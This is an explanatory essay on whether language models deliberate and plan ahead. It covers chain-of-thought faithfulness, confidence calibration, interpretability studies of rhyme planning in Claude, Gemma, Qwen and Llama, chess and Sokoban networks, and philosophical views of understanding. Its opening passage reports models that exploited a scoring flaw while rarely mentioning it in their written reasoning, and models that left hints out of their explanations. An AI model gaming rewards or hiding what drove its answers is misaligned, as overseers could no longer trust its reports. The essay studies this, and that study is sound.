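A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When adding the hint switched a model's answer to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

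The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Someone reading that reasoning would have seen an argument for the wrong answer, but not the reason the model gave it. This is at least consistent with a learned response followed by a justification.

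People also leave influences out when they explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. They may have compared the stockings carefully and still been wrong about why they chose the pair they did. Similarly, a model that omits a hint from its explanation has given an incomplete report, but it may still have deliberated.

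A model can also easily use a simple hint without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, made the hints harder to use. When a model had to work through a complicated hint to get the answer, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. In the same way, a person can add 7 and 5 in their head but needs paper for a long division. Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model can't reach that answer without it. A judge can check this by testing whether the model fails when it can't write out its reasoning.

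These experiments used models from 2025 and earlier, so the percentages may be out of date.

### Length and difficulty

If written reasoning is deliberation, harder problems should usually need more of it. Andrea de Varda and colleagues tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). Across several kinds of problem, models tended to write more on problems that took people longer.

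But the length of a model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it is deliberating. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Xingyu Chen and colleagues showed that an early reasoning model worked out 2 + 3 and then produced another dozen solutions. On the Tower of Hanoi, models wrote less as the puzzles approached the sizes at which the models failed. In the game with four buttons, one of OpenAI's open models wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens while choosing which buttons to try and only 2,000 to 5,000 on its final answer, although extra reasoning improved the final answer more than it improved the choice of buttons.

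Even if the length of a model's reasoning perfectly matched the difficulty of each problem, the model could simply have learned that problems with long numbers and technical words come with long solutions. A judge could compare its responses to 48,271 × 60,593 × 0 and 48,271 × 60,593. The two problems look about equally hard, but anyone who considers what the zero does can answer the first immediately. A model that writes pages about both is responding to how the problems look.

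### Confidence and accuracy

A language model can do something like Hampton's memory test by stating its confidence in its answers. Researchers call it *calibrated* if that confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Miao Xiong and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) that models of the time were usually overconfident and mostly gave round figures between 80% and 100%.

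The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can be more accurate than its replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, but matched it less closely after the later stages. Training a model to give better replies can therefore make its confidence less informative, even if the model still contains the information.

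Calibration alone doesn't show that a model can distinguish its doubtful answers from its reliable ones. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right and gives 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but so is a monkey that declines at random and is right 70% of the time whether or not it had the option to decline. Suppose another model gives 95% confidence on 60 questions and gets 57 right, then gives 32.5% on the other 40 and gets 13 right. It has the same overall accuracy and is just as well calibrated, but its confidence ratings also show users which answers to check.

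However, a model, like the dolphin, may have learned only which kinds of question are difficult. Obscure dates are hard for nearly every model, so a model's low confidence about them may not reflect what it knows itself. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using two models with different training data. Each tended to be more confident about questions only it could answer than about questions only the other could. The difference was small, but knowing which questions are generally hard wouldn't produce it. This suggests that a model's confidence can depend partly on what it has learned, though a model could have this information without using it to decide what to do.

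## Looking for a plan inside the system

A poet who needs a rhyme for "grab it" can choose "rabbit" first and write the next line towards it, or she can start the line and look for a rhyme when she reaches the end. Both methods can produce the same poem, so readers can't always tell which she used. With a language model, researchers can examine the internal activity as well as the poem. If the model selected "rabbit" first, some of that activity should represent "rabbit" before the line begins, and changing it should change the line.

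A model's explanation of how it did something may not match what happened inside it, so researchers need to look inside as well. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got the answer. Its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Inside the model, the researchers found two paths working at once. One estimated the answer at about 92, the other determined from the 6 and the 9 that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95.

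### Information that is present and information that is used

At each token, a language model's internal activity is a list of thousands of numbers. Suppose there were only two numbers, and they averaged 4 and 2 at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", but 1 and 5 at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain".

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read information from these numbers. Here it could subtract the first number from the second. The result is about −2 for "sick" lines and +4 for "pain" lines, so a positive result means the line rhymes with "pain". If the probe works on new lines, the numbers contain information about the rhyme.

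An *intervention* changes the numbers to see whether the output changes. The researcher adds the difference between the two averages, −3 and +3, to the numbers for a "sick" line, which makes them look like those of a "pain" line. If the model's next line now ends in "rain" instead of "trick", the model was using those numbers. If it still ends in "trick", the numbers contained the information, but the model got its rhyme from somewhere else.

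A probe can predict a model's later output even when the model isn't planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output several numbers ahead, but the model only has to add 2 each time.

A complicated probe may also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board or the rules. Their probe recovered the position of the pieces from the network's activity, but it was complicated enough that it might have worked out the position from the moves. But when they changed the activity to match a different position, the network predicted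 moves that were legal in that position. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that a very simple probe also works, as long as it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A researcher who looks for the wrong categories can therefore miss information that the network contains.

Changing the activity inside a system can help distinguish between two explanations of the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas wouldn't produce that answer. They also found a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps,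 so the explanations weren't mutually exclusive.

A large enough intervention will disrupt almost any network, so researchers need to show that the output changes in the predicted direction and that other interventions of similar size don't have the same effect. An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret if the network stores the same information in two places. Adding a signal can show that the network is able to respond to it, but researchers need to remove the signal to test whether the network was relying on it.

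### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyme using a more readable copy of part of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The copy contains 30 million *features*, units that each tend to be active for one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. The researchers traced which features contributed to an output, used this to form a hypothesis, and tested it by intervening in the original model.

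The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with the sound and the subject leading it to "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

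When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model usually ended the line with "habit", and the words before it changed too. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which favoured the word "like". So the model wrote "like" partly to lead up to "rabbit", which counts as planning.

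The researchers could also insert a word. They took a feature for "green" from another poem and activated it at the line break while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", which made the line likely to end in "green". The same change at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an inserted "rabbit" or "green" 70% of the time, and the rest of the line usually made sense. After a first line about moonlight, for example, inserting "rabbit" produced a path lit up for "a lone white rabbit". In another poem, inserting "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature stood for the animal as well as the word. These lines are hard to explain as memorised poetry, because few existing couplets go from moonlight to rabbits without rhyming.

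The experiment doesn't establish how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the readable copy may have lacked the right features. They also say their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The couplet also doesn't show deliberation as the previous section defined it, because although two candidate words were active at once, nobody has shown that the model compared how the two lines would turn out.

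### What would count as a plan

Later researchers turned the rabbit experiment into explicit criteria. Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation of a future word or idea that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word more than one token later.
- *Backward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

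The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" didn't shape the words before it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned similar conditions into a partly automatic test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a feature that favours a particular later word, then suppress that feature early. They count it as planning only if the suppression changes the next word, changes at least one word between that and the planned word, and removes the planned word from the output. They make no judgement if suppressing the feature produces nonsense, or if the planned word was already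 in the prompt, since the model may only be attending to it.

But changing the earlier words doesn't necessarily make them prepare for the later one. A poet startled halfway through a line may write different words that don't lead to any particular rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the line leads to its rhyme. They hid the first line, deleted the last word of the second and asked the model to fill it in. One of their examples is "And stood for years, enduring every ...", which the model had originally finished with "trick" to rhyme with "brick". Suppose it now supplies an "-ick" word 20% of the time, compared with 2% for lines written to other rhymes. The earlier words alone would then make an "-ick" rhyme ten times as likely.

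### What other models do

Claude's developer doesn't release the model itself, so outsiders can't repeat the rabbit experiment. The follow-up studies used Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which are open models that anyone can download. Developers describe the size of these models by how many billions of adjustable numbers they contain.

Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot, which ends in "grab it", to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes well, but nothing inside it met their conditions for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word. It seems to have improvised the rhyme from the sound of "grab it" and the idea of being compelled to do something.

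The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which the programming language Python calls item 1. When the model was about to write the comma that introduces the instruction about what to sort by, a feature for the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote "1", and produced a program that failed its test. So whether a model plans can depend on the task, and even on which part of the task it has reached.

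Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion adjustable numbers. Their first task required looking only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common word, while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Features for "accountant" were already active in the largest model before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features' activity by five often corrected models that had been choosing "a". Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

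The Qwen models showed much less planning in couplets. The researchers collected 985 first lines and, at the end of each, replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, a moderate success given that they rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without interference. The words leading up to the rhyme in the second line often changed too, but these changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the swap still in place, a model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original unfinished line as from the changed one.

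According to Hanna and Ameisen, these models seem instead to retrieve the sound of the first line's ending only as the second line nears its end, and then find a word to match. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word such as "night" became active slightly earlier, in time to set up a phrase like "in the night".

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion adjustable numbers: hidden planning is universal in language models, though weaker in small ones. Their intervention works like the example with "sick" and "pain". They averaged a model's activity over 85 first lines for each rhyme, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token in a new line. When they added it at the last word of the first line, all the models tended to switch to the new rhyme. In the test with the hidden first line, every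 model found the right rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under the intervention usually led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to theirs.

They also tried the intervention at the line break, where the representation of "rabbit" had appeared in Claude. It had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In four couplets from the 9B model, they traced most of the effect on the second line to two *attention heads*, parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

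*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) focused on the line break and compared probes with interventions in 14 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break could often predict the rhyming word the model would write about eight tokens later. In every Gemma model and the largest Qwen and Llama models, they did better than probes at the first word of the second line, and the advantage grew with model size. The probe results alone might suggest that most large models store a plan at the line break.

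Ma and Rui then used *patching*, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fear" and copied its activity at one token into a run on the same line ending in "fright". The model's second line then ended with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activity in every layer.

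| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Like the three models above, the other ten did not, with at most 7% in the last column. Each figure comes from 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large for that uncertainty to explain.

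In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30 of 62, just as patching the line break began to work. The model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break around that layer. Five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect at the line break. As a check, Ma and Rui took two models and replaced the activity at the last word of the first line with zeros or with activity from a sentence about the weather. Neither replacement produced the new rhyme more than occasionally, so disruption alone doesn't explain the results.

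### Why the studies seem to disagree

One study concluded that planning is universal, another that large models seldom plan when writing couplets, and a third that only one model in 14 uses the line break. These conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things.

Changing the last word of the first line is a poor test of planning, because even a model that improvises will use that word when it needs a rhyme. If someone secretly changes "brick" to "rain" in a poet's notebook, her next line will probably end differently even if she never thinks ahead. This intervention worked in all 23 models, which shows that they get the rhyme from that word but doesn't show when they begin to prepare for it.

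The hidden-line test is better evidence because it shows that the earlier words help to produce the rhyme. But it removes only the last word, so the preparation may have started just before that. A model would pass whether it chose "night" before starting the line or only just before writing "in the" to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found that plans were rare and local, while Maar and colleagues found widespread success. Both findings could be right if most preparation happens within the last few words.

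The studies also differ in what they count as a plan's content. Claude had features for particular words, while the Qwen models mostly represented sounds, with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. A poet who has decided only that her line will end in "-ight" has less to guide the rest of the line than one who has chosen "night". Nainani and colleagues test for a particular future word, so they could miss a plan for a sound.

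A plan also doesn't have to be stored at the line break. A Llama model could, in principle, prepare its whole second line from the activity at "fright" without copying anything to the next token. Ma and Rui's result is evidence against the use of a plan at one location in that model, and against treating a probe's success there as proof that the model uses what the probe detects. Their study didn't include Gemma2 9B, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that this model also uses the line break. Size alone can't explain why a 9-billion-parameter model uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't, and nobody has yet established what does.

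A joint experiment could resolve much of this. Researchers would give all these models the same first lines and swap the rhyme at the last word, at the line break, or at both in case either is enough on its own. They would then cut each second line short after two words, four words and so on, hide the first line, and measure how well the fragment leads to the new rhyme. The shortest fragment that does so better than chance would show how far ahead the model had prepared. Developers would have to run the experiment on their own unreleased models, including the strongest ones, which none of these studies covers.

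### Chess without search

Chess is a second case where skilled behaviour could come from looking ahead or from something else. Conventional chess programs *search*, meaning they try out possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to play without searching. The network estimates how likely each legal move is to lead to a win, and a simple program plays the move with the highest estimate. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site.

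The network learned from estimates made by Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search. The researchers used Stockfish to score positions from ten million games, which gave about 15 billion examples. Stockfish had therefore done much of the looking ahead before the network played a move. But the network wasn't just repeating Stockfish's scores, because games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded.

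When several moves were all almost certain to win, the network could also keep switching between ways of winning without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such cases. A system that judges every position afresh has no reason to stick to one way of winning, whereas someone carrying out a plan would tend to do so.

"Without search" means only that the programmers didn't build search into the system. A network might still learn to do something like search within its own layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for this in a different network, from the program Leela Chess Zero. This network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where information about a future move might be.

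The researchers gave the chess network puzzles in which the best first move makes sense only because of what follows. A simple probe could identify the player's best move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. Interventions showed that the network used this kind of information. Disturbing the activity on the square where that later move would end often affected the choice of first move unusually strongly. Some attention heads also carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones.

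Later work extended both findings. Diogo Cruz, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reported that the same network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies a lot between positions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used probes to read from inside the network where it was going to push the boxes, and changing that information changed its moves. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra computing time before moving. It seemed to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to revise routes that didn't work. This is closer to deliberation than anything yet found in studies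 of couplet writing, though the network can do it only in one small game.

### What a plan shows about understanding

If a representation of "rabbit" causes a model to write "like", the model has planned at least one word. Whether that is a step towards understanding depends on what understanding is, and researchers disagree. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

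On one account, understanding is an ability shown in behaviour. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that understanding is part of knowing how to do something. Someone understands rhyme if she can find a rhyme for an unfamiliar word, notice a bad one and repair it. Dennett's intentional stance is similar, since it treats successful prediction as nearly all there is to having beliefs. On this account, a hidden plan matters only as evidence of what the model could do in other situations. Gemma-2-2B's improvised couplet would show as much understanding as Claude's planned one if both models could rhyme equally well in new circumstances. The usual objection is Block's imaginary machine, which would have the ability without any intelligence of its own.

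Others think that understanding requires an internal model of the thing understood. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that animals and people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before acting. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of this idea for language models. The weak version requires that a probe can read the state of the world from the network's activity. The strong version also requires that the representation be consistent, affect what the network does and carry over to new situations.

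A network can have the weak version without the strong one. Before their orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance fell sharply when the researchers forced them to take unusual but legal detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' predictions also contained many impossible streets.

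Claude's "rabbit" meets more of the strong version's requirements, because it affects the output and works in poems about moonlight and rain. But it models only a small part of a line of verse. It shows that the network can use an ending to choose what comes before it, which is some grasp of how a couplet works, but not that the network could explain why a rhyme doesn't work or that it has a consistent picture of rabbits.

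A third view is that understanding requires a connection to the world outside language. In John Searle's "Chinese room" (1980), a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to produce fluent Chinese answers, and Searle says this person understands none of them. Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can manage small talk but can't help when an islander asks how to fight off a bear. If this view is right, having a plan for the word "rabbit" brings a model no closer to understanding, because the plan connects words only with other words.

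There are two main replies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and text contains a great many of these relations. People understand "prime number" and "justice", for example, without having seen either. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that we can refer to a distant galaxy we have never observed, because other people used its name before us. A model trained on those people's writing might refer to it for the same reason.

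Rhyme tests this dispute because it depends on sound. "Rabbit" and "grab it" are spelled differently, and a network trained on text has never heard either, yet it has learned enough about how words sound to pair them. Similarly, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text arrange their internal representations of colour words somewhat as people perceive the colours, with similar shades close together. Text evidently carries much information about things outside it. Someone who holds Searle's view can still reply that having information about a sound is not the same as hearing it.

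### People are not inspected this way

We credit a poet with planning her rhymes without looking in her brain for the planned word. Anthropic notes that even neuroscientists don't know in detail how their own brains work. Turing remarked in 1950 that instead of continually arguing over whether other people think, we follow the "polite convention" that everyone does. Demanding internal evidence only from machines therefore looks like a double standard, an example of the anthropocentric bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

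The objection is right that internal evidence shouldn't be required. If a model did well on tests where every plausible rival explanation predicted failure, it would deserve credit whether or not anyone had found the mechanism. A failed search for the mechanism is also only weak evidence that none exists, while the tools for reading networks miss so much of what happens in them.

But there is a reason to start from different odds for a human poet and a language model. Suppose a good couplet favours planning over improvising by 2 to 1. A reader who already thinks it 10 to 1 that a human poet plans her rhymes ends up at 20 to 1. If the same reader thinks it 1 to 4 that an unfamiliar model does, the couplet raises the odds only to 1 to 2. The higher starting odds for the poet are justified because the reader is also a person, may have planned rhymes, and can ask other people who have. Human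 brains also develop in much the same way, so one poet is a fair guide to another. The rhyme studies suggest that one language model is a poor guide to another, since even Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, which belong to the same family, handle the line break differently.

Doctors look at brain activity when a patient's behaviour can't show whether they understand. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues described a woman who had shown no sign of responding to anyone since a road accident five months earlier. They placed her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. Each request produced activity in the same brain areas as in healthy volunteers. Most people took this as evidence that she had understood the instructions, although she had made no visible response.
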